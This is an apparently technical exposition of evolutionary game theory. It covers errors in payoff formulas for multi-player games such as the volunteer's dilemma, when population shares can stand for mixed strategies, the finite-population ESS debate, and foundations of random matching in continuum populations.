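In the volunteer's dilemma, the second formula gives the correct payoff for volunteers, because they earn 3 in every group, but it overstates the payoff for abstainers. When half the population volunteers, there are eight equally likely ordered groups of three. Seven contain an abstainer, and six of those also contain a volunteer, so the formula gives abstainers 6/7 of 4, or 3.43. But those seven groups contain twelve abstainers in total, and three of them are in the group with no volunteer, so the correct payoff is 9/12 of 4, or 3.

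The second formula gives an abstainer a payoff of 12x/(1 + x + x²) when the share of volunteers is x. Setting this equal to 3 gives x² − 3x + 1 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or 0.382. The predicted rest point falls from 0.5 to 0.382, and the chance that a group has no volunteer nearly doubles, from 0.125 to 0.236. Abstainers actually earn 2.47 at x = 0.382, which is less than 3, so volunteering would still be spreading.

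A regret check that uses the same faulty payoffs will miss this error, because the two strategies look equally good at 0.382. The correct regret there is 0.33. The error can also be found by comparing the population average with the average payoff per player across random groups. At an even split, both averages are 3 with the correct payoffs, but the faulty payoffs give a population average of 3.21.

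The error can also reverse a ranking, as it does in the auction table. When each strategy makes up a third of the population, the correct payoffs are 38.8 for bidding 0.3 and 37.2 for bidding 0.5. The second formula gives 36.4 and 37.2, which puts the wrong strategy ahead. If the 0.7 bidders have died out, bidding 0.3 has a higher payoff than bidding 0.5 against every possible pair of co-players, but the second formula still ranks 0.5 higher whenever 0.3 bidders make up between about 2% and 40% of the population.

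The second formula gives worse results for the public goods game. In the earlier example with groups of five and r = 6, the correct payoffs with replacement put contributors 0.2 ahead in every state. The second formula puts them 0.81 behind at an even split, and any population that starts with between about 6% and 94% contributors would fall to about 6%. At an even split, 31 of every 32 groups contain a contributor and just as many contain a free rider, so the formula averages both strategies' payoffs over almost the same groups, and free riders do better in any mixed group.

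Zhang and colleagues found a similar change in a simulated hunt, in which two wolves controlled by neural networks chase a sheep. With the correct weights, one wolf ends up cooperating and the other defecting, which fits what they saw on screen. There is also an unstable equilibrium in which the wolves cooperate with probabilities 0.32 and 0.28. The older method put an equilibrium at 0.07 for both wolves, which suggested that both would compete.

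Despite its error, the second formula is correct for a game with two strategies when one of them is very rare, because almost every group that contains the rare strategy contains it only once, and almost every group overall contains only the common strategy. The formula therefore correctly predicts whether a rare mutant can invade a uniform population. In the prisoner's dilemma, both formulas predict that defection wins, but the second exaggerates how fast. Testing the second formula on the prisoner's dilemma would therefore not reveal the error to someone who looked only at where the population ends up.

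Two-player games of wins and losses are also safe, at least for locating equilibria. Tuyls and colleagues illustrate their method with versions of the Go program AlphaGo. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and equal opponents each win half the time, the second formula multiplies a strategy's distance from a 50% win rate by 2/(2 − xⱼ). A mixture in which every strategy wins half its games therefore stays a rest point, although the path around it changes. The same is not true of markets. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a simulated market in which uninformed traders, partly informed traders and insiders coexist when traders pay more for more information. Faulty weights shift predictions such as the shares at which these groups coexist.

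### Why a larger population does not help

The errors from drawing without replacement shrink as N grows, but this one does not, because N does not appear in the formula. At an even split in the prisoner's dilemma, the second formula gives a cooperator 1 and a defector 3.67, which are exactly the payoffs in a population of four when pairs are drawn without replacement. A modeller who uses the second formula to model an infinite population therefore gets the payoffs of a very small one. More simulation runs would not remove the error, because they would only make the estimate of the wrong average more precise.

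The formula becomes accurate if the modeller instead applies it to the with-replacement table for ten replicators and treats all ten as the group, so that n = 10. A cooperator's payoff at an even split is then 1.501, and it approaches 1.5 as the number of replicators grows. The table's entries already average over the pairs a cooperator might join, and in a large population the number of cooperators is usually close to its expected share, so weighting by that number makes little difference. But Wellman and colleagues state the formula with the group size n and offer it as a substitute for the calculation on the original table, where the weights kⱼ are needed.

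## When population shares can stand for a mixed strategy

The formulas so far use x for both the share of people who volunteer and the probability that a given co-player volunteers. A population in which half the members always volunteer and half never do therefore has the same x as one in which every member volunteers with probability 1/2. How the groups form determines whether a modeller can treat the two populations as equivalent.

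### Why only the average matters in an infinite population

Let person j volunteer with probability pⱼ, and let m be the average of these probabilities over the population. A pure volunteer has pⱼ = 1 and a pure abstainer has pⱼ = 0.

Suppose groups are formed by sampling with replacement. Each place in a group is filled by person j with probability 1/N, and person j volunteers with probability pⱼ, so the place holds a volunteer with probability (p₁ + … + p_N)/N, which is m. The places are drawn independently, so the number of volunteers among n − 1 co-players is binomial with parameter m. A focal player who volunteers with probability q therefore earns qV(m) + (1 − q)A(m) for any p₁, …, p_N with mean m.

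Algebraically, this works because expected payoffs are *multilinear*, meaning each co-player's probability enters only to the first power. For example, the chance that two co-players both abstain is (1 − p)(1 − p′). When co-players are drawn independently, the average of such a product is the product of the averages, so m can replace each co-player's probability. With more than two strategies, the same argument applies to each co-player's whole list of probabilities.

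The proof's one condition in a finite population is that anyone who fills two places must randomise separately for each. Suppose ten people each toss a fair coin only once per game to decide whether to abstain. Two places then both hold an abstainer with probability 0.275 instead of 0.25, because the same person fills both places one time in ten. In an infinite population, the probability of such a repeat is zero, so the condition makes no difference.

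### What changes when co-players are different people

Without replacement, the co-players are no longer independent. Take a focal player and the M = N − 1 other people. Let their probabilities of choosing some action have mean m and variance v (the average squared distance from m). To find the chance that two different people both choose the action, add up pᵢpⱼ over all ordered pairs and divide by the number of pairs, M(M − 1). The sum is the square of the total minus the sum of the squares:

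(Mm)² − M(m² + v).

Dividing by M(M − 1) gives

probability that both choose the action = m² − v/(M − 1).

If everybody has the same probability of choosing the action, v is zero and the chance is m², as in an infinite population. Otherwise the chance is lower, because drawing one person who is likely to choose the action leaves fewer such people for the second draw.

With ten others who volunteer half the time on average, the volunteer's dilemma looks like this to the focal player:

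| The ten others | Variance | Chance that both co-players abstain | Payoff from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteer with probability 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 3.00 |
| Five with probability 0.3, five with 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.246 | 3.02 |
| Five always volunteer, five never do | 0.25 | 0.222 | 3.11 |

Volunteering gives a payoff of 3 in every row. The focal player is indifferent when she is among ten coin-tossers, but she should abstain when she is among five volunteers and five abstainers. She can't tell which situation she is in if she knows only that people volunteer half the time.

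The gap shrinks as the population grows, to 0.0025 with a hundred others. It also depends on group size. In groups of four, the chance that all three co-players abstain is 0.125 if they are drawn from ten coin-tossers and 0.083 if they are drawn from five volunteers and five abstainers. By Maclaurin's inequality, for a given average chance of volunteering, differences between people can only lower the chance that nobody volunteers.

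How much this matters depends on the curvature of the payoffs. In a group of three, let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the payoffs from abstaining when none, one or two of the co-players volunteer. Variation among the others changes the expected payoff by

−(a₀ − 2a₁ + a₂) × v/(M − 1).

In the volunteer's dilemma, the bracket is 0 − 8 + 4 = −4, which produces the gain of 0.11 in the table. In the linear public goods game, each extra contributor adds the same amount, so the bracket is zero and the variance has no effect. The variance also has no effect in groups of two, because there is only one co-player to draw.

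Even then the difference behind the spite effect remains, because volunteers and abstainers face slightly different odds, while coin-tossers all face the same odds. Both differences benefit the population of pure strategists as a whole, because fixed strategies spread volunteers more evenly over the groups than coin tosses do. If five of ten people always volunteer and the other five never do, a group of three drawn from the ten contains no volunteer with probability 1/12, compared with 1/8 if all ten toss coins, and the average payoff is 3.17 instead of 3.

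### What the infinite model leaves open

The equivalence in an infinite population makes payoffs easy to calculate, but it also means that the model cannot predict whether individuals randomize or always make the same choice. At m = 1/2, volunteering and abstaining both have a payoff of 3, so every mixture of the two does too. Selection therefore equally favors a population of coin-tossers, one split evenly between volunteers and abstainers, and any blend of these populations.

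*Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games in the Unified Perspective of Adaptive Dynamics* (Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues, 2001) describes the same situation for two-player games. Fitness is linear in a player's own strategy, and once a mixed ESS is established the slope is zero, so every strategy that uses the same actions does equally well. The paper contrasts this with traits such as body size, where the common type should outperform rare variants. A biologist who finds that two behaviours do equally well therefore has evidence for the equilibrium, but would have to follow the same individuals over several encounters to learn whether they randomise.

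The replicator equation doesn't resolve the matter. Suppose the population contains pure volunteers, pure abstainers and coin-tossers. A type that volunteers with probability p has a share that grows at the rate (p − m)[V(m) − A(m)]. Adding the growth rates of the two pure types gives exactly twice the growth rate of the coin-tossers, so the quantity

(share of volunteers × share of abstainers) / (share of coin-tossers)²

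never changes. The population moves to m = 1/2 and stops there, in a composition fixed by where it began. If it starts with 10% volunteers, 80% abstainers and 10% coin-tossers, it ends with 15% coin-tossers. If it starts with 5% volunteers, 15% abstainers and 80% coin-tossers, it ends with 82%. Selection corrects the average and barely touches the rest.

Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, call such predictions "degenerate". One of their examples is the sex ratio, where a balanced population may consist of parents who all produce sons and daughters equally or of parents who specialise. Another is the *hawk-dove game*, in which two animals contest a prize. A hawk escalates, a dove retreats from a hawk, and two hawks risk an injury whose cost exceeds the value of the prize. In the infinite model, the equilibrium frequency of hawkish behaviour is the value of the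 prize divided by the cost of injury, whether the behaviour comes from pure hawks or from animals that are sometimes hawkish.

### The dispute over mixed strategies in finite populations

In a finite population the two payoffs are no longer equal, and researchers have disagreed about which strategy earns more. In one example, a member of a population of ten coin-tossers mutates into a pure abstainer. She meets only coin-tossers and earns 3. The remaining coin-tossers earn less when they meet her, so they average 2.89. The mutant does better even though the coin-tossers are using an ESS.

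In a population of N, a lone abstainer has an advantage of 1/(N − 1) over the rest. Two abstainers have a much smaller advantage, and three do worse than the rest. This holds for every population of four or more, so abstainers make up a negligible share of a large population, although selection doesn't remove the last two.

The trick works against almost any mixed ESS in a two-player game. In a population that uses the mixed strategy, every action in the mix earns the same payoff. But the incumbents generally do better against some of those actions than others. Their payoff against each other is the average across these actions, so they do worse than that against at least one of them. A lone mutant who always takes that action earns the usual payoff and lowers the incumbents' payoff below it.

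Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, traces the problem to Riley in 1979 and Vickery in 1987, who showed that a mutant can invade a finite population that uses an ESS in the original sense. Vickery's paper was titled *How to cheat against a simple mixed strategy ESS*. John Maynard Smith, who had introduced the ESS with George Price, responded in 1988 with *Can a mixed strategy be stable in a finite population?*, and Vickery replied the same year. Schaffer's finite-population definition, also from 1988, came out of this discussion.

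Under Schaffer's definition a mixed strategy can still resist a lone mutant, but its probabilities must differ from those in an infinite population. Neill reports Schaffer's result that the stable strategy in the hawk-dove game escalates more often in a finite population, and that the difference disappears as the population grows. For the volunteer's dilemma in a population of ten, the same calculation gives a stable probability of volunteering of 0.433, while pure strategists balance when the share of volunteers is 0.423, as computed earlier. In a population of four, the stable probability is 0.134 and the balanced share is 0.294. So in a small population, the balanced share of volunteers and the stable probability of volunteering cannot stand for each other.

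Neill argues that an advantage that shrinks like 1/N can still matter, because a few surviving mutants can affect what happens later. In one of Neill's examples, a mutant of type A earns 2 against the common type, the same as the common type earns against itself. The common type earns 0 against A, and A earns −1 against itself. The two types earn the same when there are three mutants, however large the population is. If a second type of mutant then arrives, and it and A each earn 1,000 against the other, the two together take over. In an infinite population, the first mutants would have disappeared before the second type arrived. Neill assumes that the surviving mutants don't die out by chance, which is a large assumption when there are only three of them.

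For games with two strategies, however, Rivasplata, Rychtář and Sykes conclude that an ESS in Maynard Smith's original sense still works in large populations as long as it does well against itself.

So far finite size has hurt the randomisers, but chance can also help them. In a population of pure volunteers and pure abstainers, random births and deaths keep pushing the share of volunteers away from 1/2, and the more common type then earns less than the rarer one. A coin-tosser's lead over the population average is (1/2 − m)[V(m) − A(m)], which is close to 4(m − 1/2)² near the balance. This lead is never negative, and it is 0.036 when 60% volunteer. If the share fluctuates about as much as the proportion of heads in N coin tosses, the lead averages roughly 1/N.

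That is the same order as the lone abstainer's lead over the coin-tossers. Orzack and Hines reach this conclusion in general. Finite size has effects that both favour and disfavour a population in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy, and because these effects are of equal order in population size, neither can be said to predominate. They therefore ran simulations, in which populations where everyone used the ESS evolved much less often than earlier work had reported. The probability depended on the population size, the form of competition and the starting strategies. It seems right to conclude that there is no general answer to whether a mixed ESS persists, and that a modeller who needs an answer has to specify these details.

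Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, argued that natural selection distinguishes between randomisers and a mixture of pure types "in subtle ways". They examine a series of models, from fluctuating selection to a finite hawk-dove game, and find important limits to the ESS framework. Under fluctuating selection, the equivalence can fail even in an infinite population. Suppose one behaviour leaves three offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, the other does the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally common. In the long run, a pure type multiplies by √3, or about 1.73, per year. A large family of individuals who each toss a coin multiplies by 2 every year, because half of them are always suited to the weather. The randomisers therefore outgrow either pure type, although both behaviours have the same average number of offspring.

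### Mass action with a finite number of people

Nash's mass-action interpretation requires less than evolutionary stability. It requires only a population of pure strategists in the right proportions, none of whom would gain by switching strategies. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* shows that even this weaker condition can fail.

In a *coordination game*, two players get 1 each if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. Choosing each option half the time is an equilibrium. Suppose ten people play in random pairs, with five committed to each option. Each person's choice matches that of four of the nine others and differs from that of five, so she would do better to switch. This is true in a population of any even size, and the mixed equilibrium has no finite counterpart.

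In a version of the *battle of the sexes*, players get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, the one who picked the first option gets 2 and the other gets 1. In equilibrium, each picks the first option with probability 2/3. With nine people, six of them committed to the first option, each of the six earns 0.75 and would earn 0.625 by switching. The other three also do better by staying. The same is true of the volunteer's dilemma, as in the earlier example of five volunteers among ten people.

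These games differ in what happens when a player meets slightly less of her own strategy than the population contains. The paper calls an equilibrium *non-artifactual* if every strategy in use remains a best reply after its share falls by any sufficiently small amount. In games with two players and two strategies, a mixed equilibrium is non-artifactual exactly when each strategy is a best reply to the other. This is also equivalent to the mixed strategy being *neutrally stable*, a weaker form of the ESS in which a small group of mutants may do as well as the incumbents but not better. The correction for not meeting oneself acts like a tiny mutation, so this static condition on a finite population contains an evolutionary one.

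The correspondence between population shares and a mixed strategy fails with three strategies. In rock-paper-scissors with 2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, playing each option a third of the time is neutrally stable. But if nine people are split evenly, only two of a rock player's eight opponents also play rock. She earns 1 on average and would earn 1.125 by switching to scissors, because she would face rock a quarter of the time rather than the third that the population shares suggest.

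The paper also gives a game meant to show the opposite failure, a non-artifactual mixture that is not neutrally stable. That example doesn't work, because its third strategy is the best reply to itself and a player using it would want to switch. The claim is nevertheless true, as a different game shows:

| Payoff to | Against first | Against second | Against third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | 0 | 6 | 0 |
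| Second strategy | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Third strategy | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Using each strategy a third of the time is an equilibrium. It is non-artifactual because no strategy does better against itself than the others do. Mutants who use the first strategy 40% of the time and the second 60% earn 2.88 against each other, while the incumbents earn 2.80 against them.

### Whether a population finds the right proportions

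A population may never reach an equilibrium, even if nobody would want to switch once there. Oechssler (1994), in *An Evolutionary Interpretation of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria*, studies a population of pure strategists who occasionally get the chance to change strategy. A player with that chance switches to a best reply to the current proportions of strategies in the population, unless she is already using one.

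When there are two strategies and the mixed equilibrium is the only symmetric one, the population reaches it from any starting point, provided N can be divided in the right proportions. If there are also two symmetric equilibria in pure strategies, as in the coordination game, the population moves away from the mixed equilibrium. When players leave themselves out of the calculation, the population moves away even if it starts at the mixed equilibrium.

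With three strategies, a unique mixed equilibrium no longer guarantees convergence, and in some games the population circles the equilibrium forever. Even when only one player is on the wrong strategy, that player has no incentive to switch to the strategy that is one player short. For three-strategy games in which players exclude themselves when counting population shares, Oechssler finds that the population converges if and only if no player switches once it reaches the equilibrium.

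Oechssler's players never switch between equally good strategies. In *Finite Population Dynamics and Mixed Equilibria*, Alós-Ferrer (2000) argues that this assumes the answer, since an indifferent player has no reason to stay put. In Alós-Ferrer's model, she may pick any of her best replies, so nobody in a population of identical randomisers has a reason to keep her strategy. Players in a finite population of pure strategists can have a reason, because staying may be strictly better than switching. With five volunteers among ten people, a volunteer would lose 0.11 by switching and an abstainer 0.33. These losses approach zero as N grows, so the finite population is more stable in this respect than the infinite population used to idealise it.

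For pairwise games whose mixed equilibrium uses every strategy, Alós-Ferrer's condition is that each strategy does strictly worse against itself than any other strategy does against it. Rock-paper-scissors satisfies this condition if a win gives 2, a loss 1 and a tie 0. With nine players split evenly among the three strategies, each gets 1.125 on average and could get at most 1 by switching.

The outcome also depends on what people know. To choose a best reply, a player must work out what she would earn after switching, whereas an imitator only looks at who is doing well. In the hawk-dove game, best reply leads to the equilibrium number of hawks when that is a whole number, but imitation by one person at a time keeps the population around a state with one more hawk. In the volunteer's dilemma with a population of ten, best reply settles at five volunteers, while imitation moves back and forth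 between four and five. If several people can imitate at once, the population can overshoot, and eventually everybody uses the same strategy, leaving no other strategy to copy. Before that happens, the typical proportions may stay near the equilibrium for a long time.

### Continual mutation over all mixed strategies

Mutation prevents this dead end by reintroducing lost strategies. In *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009) give each mutant a strategy chosen at random from all possible mixed strategies. They assume weak selection, where payoffs change reproduction rates only slightly, and calculate each strategy's average frequency over a long period.

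When mutations are rare, the population is uniform most of the time, and a new mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The success of strategy p then depends on its contests with each possible rival q. Writing A(p, q) for the payoff to p against q, selection favours p if the average over all q of

A(p, p) + A(p, q) − A(q, p) − A(q, q)

is positive. When mutations are frequent, all strategies are about equally common, and p does well if its payoff against this even spread is above average. At intermediate rates the condition is a weighted sum of the two.

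For the hawk-dove game, let p* be the ESS probability of escalating and μ the mutation probability multiplied by population size. The ESS is always more common than average. The most common strategy, however, escalates with probability

p*(1 + μ/2) − μ/4,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. It equals p* only if mutations are vanishingly rare or p* is 1/2. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 5, p* is 0.4, and at μ = 1 the most common strategy is 0.35. Above μ = 8 it is pure dove. Random mutants escalate half the time on average, which is more than 0.4, so retreating pays better when there are many of them.

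The differences in abundance are small. In the strongest-selection case that Tarnita and colleagues simulated, with ten individuals and μ = 1, their formula predicts that the most common strategy is only 0.8% more abundant than average and pure hawk is 2.4% less abundant. The simulations agreed well with the formula. Adding mixed strategies doesn't change the ranking of the pure strategies, so a modeller who only wants to know whether hawks or doves are more common can leave the mixed strategies out.

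These results are long-run averages for each strategy, and Tarnita and colleagues do not calculate how often the population has any particular composition. A peak near the ESS could therefore come from a population in which everyone usually plays the same mixed strategy, or from one that contains many strategies at once. When mutations are rare, it must mostly be the former, because the population is nearly always uniform. Frequent mutations keep many strategies present, and these vary so much that their average reveals little about what any one individual does.

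## Random matching in an infinite population

The payoff formulas require few assumptions about an infinite population, because they describe one player at a time. But papers often also assume that everybody is put into groups at the same moment and that the share of each kind of group is exact. In the volunteer's dilemma with x = 1/2, exactly one group in eight would then have no volunteer every time the population is matched.

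In a large finite population, random matching produces the expected proportions of groups only approximately. If 3,000 people, half of them volunteers, split at random into groups of three, about 125 of the 1,000 groups have no volunteer, but the number typically varies by about eight in either direction. In an infinite population, the proportions are supposed to be exact by the law of large numbers. Hardy and Weinberg relied on this in genetics in 1908, when Hardy wrote "suppose that the numbers are fairly large". Duffie and Sun (2007), in *Existence of Independent Random Matching*, trace its later use in game theory, monetary theory, labour economics and finance, and note that it had no mathematical foundation.

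### An average that may not exist

The infinite population is usually a *continuum*, with one person for each point between 0 and 1. A set of people makes up a share of the population equal to the set's length, so each individual's share is zero.

For simplicity, suppose players are matched in pairs and half the population volunteers. Each player scores +1 if her partner volunteers and −1 if he abstains. In a table with a row for each player and a column for each possible matching, the average along a row is that player's expected score, which is zero. The average down a column is the population's actual average score under that matching. The modeller wants nearly every column to average zero as well.

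Independence makes the columns extremely irregular. Each player's score is unrelated to the score of the player next to her, so the set of players who score +1 may be too jagged to have a length, in which case the column has no average.

A short argument shows that this problem is unavoidable in the standard set-up, the *product space*, where one can average over rows and columns in either order. If we square each column's average and take the mean over all columns, exchanging the order gives the average, over all pairs of players, of the expected product of their scores. For two different players, the expected product is zero. The pairs in which both players are the same person form the diagonal of a square, which has no area. So the mean square is zero, and almost every column averages zero, which is the law of large numbers the modeller wanted.

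But the same calculation works for the players in any interval with rational endpoints. There are only countably many such intervals, so in almost every column the scores average zero on all of them at once. The players who score +1 would then have to fill exactly half of every interval, however short. No set with a well-defined length can do that, because any set of positive length almost fills some short interval. The table therefore cannot exist in the product space. *A Mean Field Game of Sequential Testing* (2024) shows more generally that the usual product space is too small for any non-trivial family of independent variables of this kind.

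If we leave the product space, the average can be arbitrary. The standard construction of a continuum of coin tosses assigns probabilities only to events that depend on countably many coins, and "half of all the coins land heads" is not such an event. *A Theory of Continuum Economies with Idiosyncratic Shocks and Random Matchings* (Karavaev, 2008) describes Kenneth Judd's result that the set of outcomes with no well-defined distribution across the population has inner measure zero and outer measure one, so this set could have any probability from zero to one. A modeller can add the missing probabilities so that half the coins land heads, or so that, with probability one, all but countably many do, even though every coin is fair and the tosses are independent.

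### Three ways to get deterministic shares

Several authors have built models in which the shares equal their expected values. Boylan (1992), in *Laws of Large Numbers for Dynamical Systems with Randomly Matched Individuals*, replaced the continuum with a countable population, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A share is then the limiting proportion as one counts further along the list. Boylan proved that a random matching scheme exists for which the random system and the deterministic one coincide.

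The drawback is a weaker notion of a share. Each individual has share zero while the whole population has share one, so shares do not add up over infinitely many pieces, and some sets have no limiting proportion. According to Karavaev, Boylan's scheme also has to depend on who has which type, so the modeller may need a new scheme for the next round if people change strategies.

Gilboa and Matsui, in *A Model of Random Matching*, also use countable populations, with a countable list of encounters between randomly chosen individuals. They want each individual to be equally likely to be chosen. The usual rules of probability don't allow this, because infinitely many equal chances add up to zero or infinity rather than one. They therefore drop the requirement that probabilities add up over infinitely many events, which means they can't use some of the standard tools for taking limits.

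Alós-Ferrer (1998), in *Dynamical Systems with a Continuum of Randomly Matched Agents*, kept the continuum with its ordinary lengths and gave up independence instead. The paper, published in a journal in 1999, constructs processes that match agents in pairs so that, with finitely many types, the types' shares almost surely follow deterministic equations.

Karavaev illustrates the underlying technique with a circle marked half "volunteer" and half "abstainer". After the circle is spun, each person around it gets the label that stops at her place. Everyone has an even chance of either label, and exactly half the population gets each. But people standing close together nearly always get the same label, because one spin decides all the labels. The split is exact for that same reason, not because independent draws average out.

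This is good enough for the average payoff in a single round, but it is less convenient over many rounds because the construction depends on where each type sits in the interval. Alós-Ferrer proposed rearranging people of the same type into intervals before they meet again, which has no obvious interpretation in a real population. The paper warns against using it to justify informal appeals to the law of large numbers. *Random Matching of Several Infinite Populations* (Alós-Ferrer, 2002) extended the approach to several populations, as in Nash's mass-action story.

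### The exact law of large numbers

Duffie and Sun kept both the continuum and independence, but changed which sets have a size. They work in a *Fubini extension*, an enlarged version of the product space that assigns probabilities to more sets of players and outcomes and still allows the order of averaging to be exchanged. The first half of the argument about the table is then valid and gives the law of large numbers. The second half no longer leads to a contradiction, because the players who score +1 fill half of every interval but now form a set that has a size and no ordinary length.

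*The Exact Law of Large Numbers for Independent Random Matching* (Duffie and Sun, 2011) contains the main theorem. Suppose a share pₖ of the population has type k, and almost every player meets a partner of type l with probability pₗ. Suppose also that, for almost any two players, the types of their partners are independent. Then, with probability one, players of type k matched with type l make up exactly pₖpₗ of the population.

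The Hardy-Weinberg model is an example of random matching. Suppose an infinite population of gametes carries two variants of a gene, 60% A and 40% B, and pairs off at random. Exactly 36% of the new population has two A parents, 16% has two B parents and 48% has one of each. If offspring of mixed parents are equally likely to be A or B, the next share of A is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, the same as before. Any starting share p also stays the same, because p² + p(1 − p) = p.

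The theorem's content is that the share of As stays at exactly 60% in every generation of Duffie and Sun's model. In a finite population of 100 gametes, where each pair leaves two offspring and the type of each offspring of a mixed pair is drawn separately, the number of As would typically differ from 60 by three or four after one generation. With a million gametes, it would typically differ from 600,000 by about 350. These errors accumulate from one generation to the next because nothing pulls the share back to 60%.

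The 2007 paper proves that independent matchings exist. It uses nonstandard analysis, which allows a population with infinitely many members that can still be counted like a finite one. The 2011 paper shows that the set of players can be the interval from 0 to 1, but the ordinary definition of length must be extended to give sizes to more sets, while keeping all existing lengths the same.

In *Independent Random Matching*, Podczeck and Puzzello (2010) proved without nonstandard analysis that independent random matching exists for infinitely many types. A population needs infinitely many types if its members can use any mixed strategy. They argue that the choice of measure has no economic meaning because the measure serves only to make individuals negligible. This seems right for a game with a few strategies, where the more exotic sets are of no interest.

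Whatever the choice of measure, the law applies to sets of players named in advance and cannot hold for every set at once. If half the population volunteers, half of any set named in advance meets a volunteer, but a set chosen after the matching can consist entirely of players who met volunteers. Karavaev objected that Duffie and Sun's result does not cover all sets simultaneously, but Podczeck and Puzzello show that no random matching could, except in a trivial population. With finitely many strategies, the shares of all the possible matches are still all exact at once.

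Karavaev's own model drops the separate space of chance outcomes. All meetings are fixed in advance, but players don't know which member of the population they are. A player's probability of meeting a volunteer is then the share of players who meet one. This is tidy, but it doesn't allow for the matching to have gone differently.

### Why mutual meetings do not spoil independence

If i meets j, then j meets i, so their experiences must be related, which might seem to rule out independence. In a population of four with two volunteers, for example, if the volunteers meet each other, the two abstainers must also meet each other.

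The table shows how quickly this connection weakens when half the population volunteers and everyone pairs off at random. It gives an abstainer's chance of meeting a volunteer before and after the modeller learns that a particular volunteer has met another volunteer.

| Population size N | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |

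The difference is close to 1/N in a large population. It arises because the volunteer's match uses up two volunteers and because it means she did not meet this abstainer. Podczeck and Puzzello note that for any fixed number of players, the departure from independence vanishes as N grows. In the continuum, two given people meet with probability zero, and an event of probability zero cannot make anything else more or less likely. Duffie and Sun require even less, since they let each player's experience depend on that of finitely many others.

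### Pairs and larger groups

These existence theorems are for pairs, and define a matching as a rule that assigns each player one partner, whose own partner is that player. There appears to be no published counterpart for groups of three or more. Karavaev cites work by Aliprantis and colleagues that defines matching in clusters of k people, but that work concentrates on finite populations and doesn't solve the continuum problem. *Evolution leads to Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2015) assumes a continuum matched into groups of n, and explains in a footnote that its reasoning about matching concerns finite populations in the limit.

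The exact law itself has no such restriction, since it covers any suitable family of independent random variables. A modeller of the three-player volunteer's dilemma therefore has two partial substitutes.

One approach is to give every player her own independent draw of two co-player strategies, without specifying who the co-players are. *A Mean Field Competition* (2017) states the existence result needed for such draws. Exactly x(1 − x)² of the population are then volunteers facing two abstainers, and exactly 2x(1 − x)² are abstainers facing one volunteer and one abstainer. The second share is twice the first, as it would be in real groups of one volunteer and two abstainers. Because these shares are exact, average payoffs are too, and the replicator equation depends on the matching only through those averages.

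The other approach is to divide the population into fixed groups of three and draw a strategy for each seat independently. This model contains actual groups, and exactly one in eight has no volunteer when x = 1/2. But new strategies are drawn each round, so the model can't represent an individual who keeps her strategy while her companions change.

A full result would keep both the players' strategies and the membership of their groups. There is no obvious obstacle to proving one. In a finite population of N players, two given players share a group of n with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1), which goes to zero as N grows for any fixed n, just as it does for pairs. But until someone publishes a proof, a paper on n-player games cannot simply cite Duffie and Sun for its matching.

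### Time, and the route without a continuum

Duffie and Sun's dynamic results cover rounds of mutation, matching and changes of type, while the replicator equation runs in continuous time. *Continuous Time Random Matching* (Duffie, Qiao and Sun, 2025) provided the first rigorous foundation for continuous-time matching in a continuum, where the shares of the types follow a system of differential equations. *Dynamic Directed Random Matching* (Duffie, Qiao and Sun, 2015) covers matching that favours some encounters over others. It lets the chance of a meeting depend on both types, provided that equal shares of the population are matched on each side. If volunteers are 20% of the population and each meets an abstainer with probability 0.4, each abstainer must meet a volunteer with probability 0.1, so that the matched volunteers and the matched abstainers each make up 8% of the population.

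A modeller can also avoid the continuum by starting with N people and treating the differential equation as an approximation for large N. Measurability is then not a problem, because every set of people in a finite population makes up a definite share of it. *Law of large numbers for dynamic bargaining markets* takes this approach for traders who meet at random, and Boylan showed that the deterministic model is a good approximation over finitely many periods if the population is large enough.

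On the continuum route, the modeller must assume independence and check that an existence theorem covers her group size, set of strategies and treatment of time. She then gets exact shares in every round, but the theorem doesn't involve N, so it gives no information about the error in a population of 100. On the finite route, she must specify how groups form and how people change strategies, and then bound the error over a stated period. The length of that period matters. *Large Population Limits for Evolutionary Dynamics with Random Matching* (2012) presents a model whose long-run behaviour under random matching need not approach the behaviour computed from expected payoffs, even as N goes to infinity. The finite route is usually better for an application to a real population, because the modeller needs to know the size of the error.

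## When players meet only a few groups before they revise

Exact matching fixes the share of players who have each kind of experience, but an individual player's experience can still differ from the average. When half the population volunteers, an abstainer's expected payoff is 3. After one group, she has either 4, with probability 3/4, or 0. After a hundred groups, her average is typically within about 0.17 of 3. *Matching noise* is this gap between players' actual and expected payoffs, and the replicator equation leaves it out.

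Whether the omission matters depends largely on the *revision rule*, which determines how players change strategy in response to payoffs. Under some rules the noise cancels out after players meet a single group, but under others even a tiny amount can change the long-run prediction.

### Copying one person who earned more

Suppose a player compares her latest payoff with that of one other person and, if the other person's was higher, copies that person with probability proportional to the difference. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof that this rule leads to the replicator equation in a large population, even if everyone has played only one game. The proof covers games with any number of players.

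The noise averages out because the rule is linear. When a volunteer and an abstainer compare payoffs, the expected change in the number of volunteers is proportional to the volunteer's payoff minus the abstainer's. On average, this difference equals the difference between their expected payoffs, however widely individual payoffs vary.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the payoffs of the two types differ by at most 3. An abstainer who earned nothing therefore always copies a volunteer, and a volunteer copies an abstainer who earned 4 with probability 1/3. When half the population volunteers, the first switch happens in 1/4 of the comparisons and the second in 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, so they balance at x = 1/2, as the replicator equation predicts.

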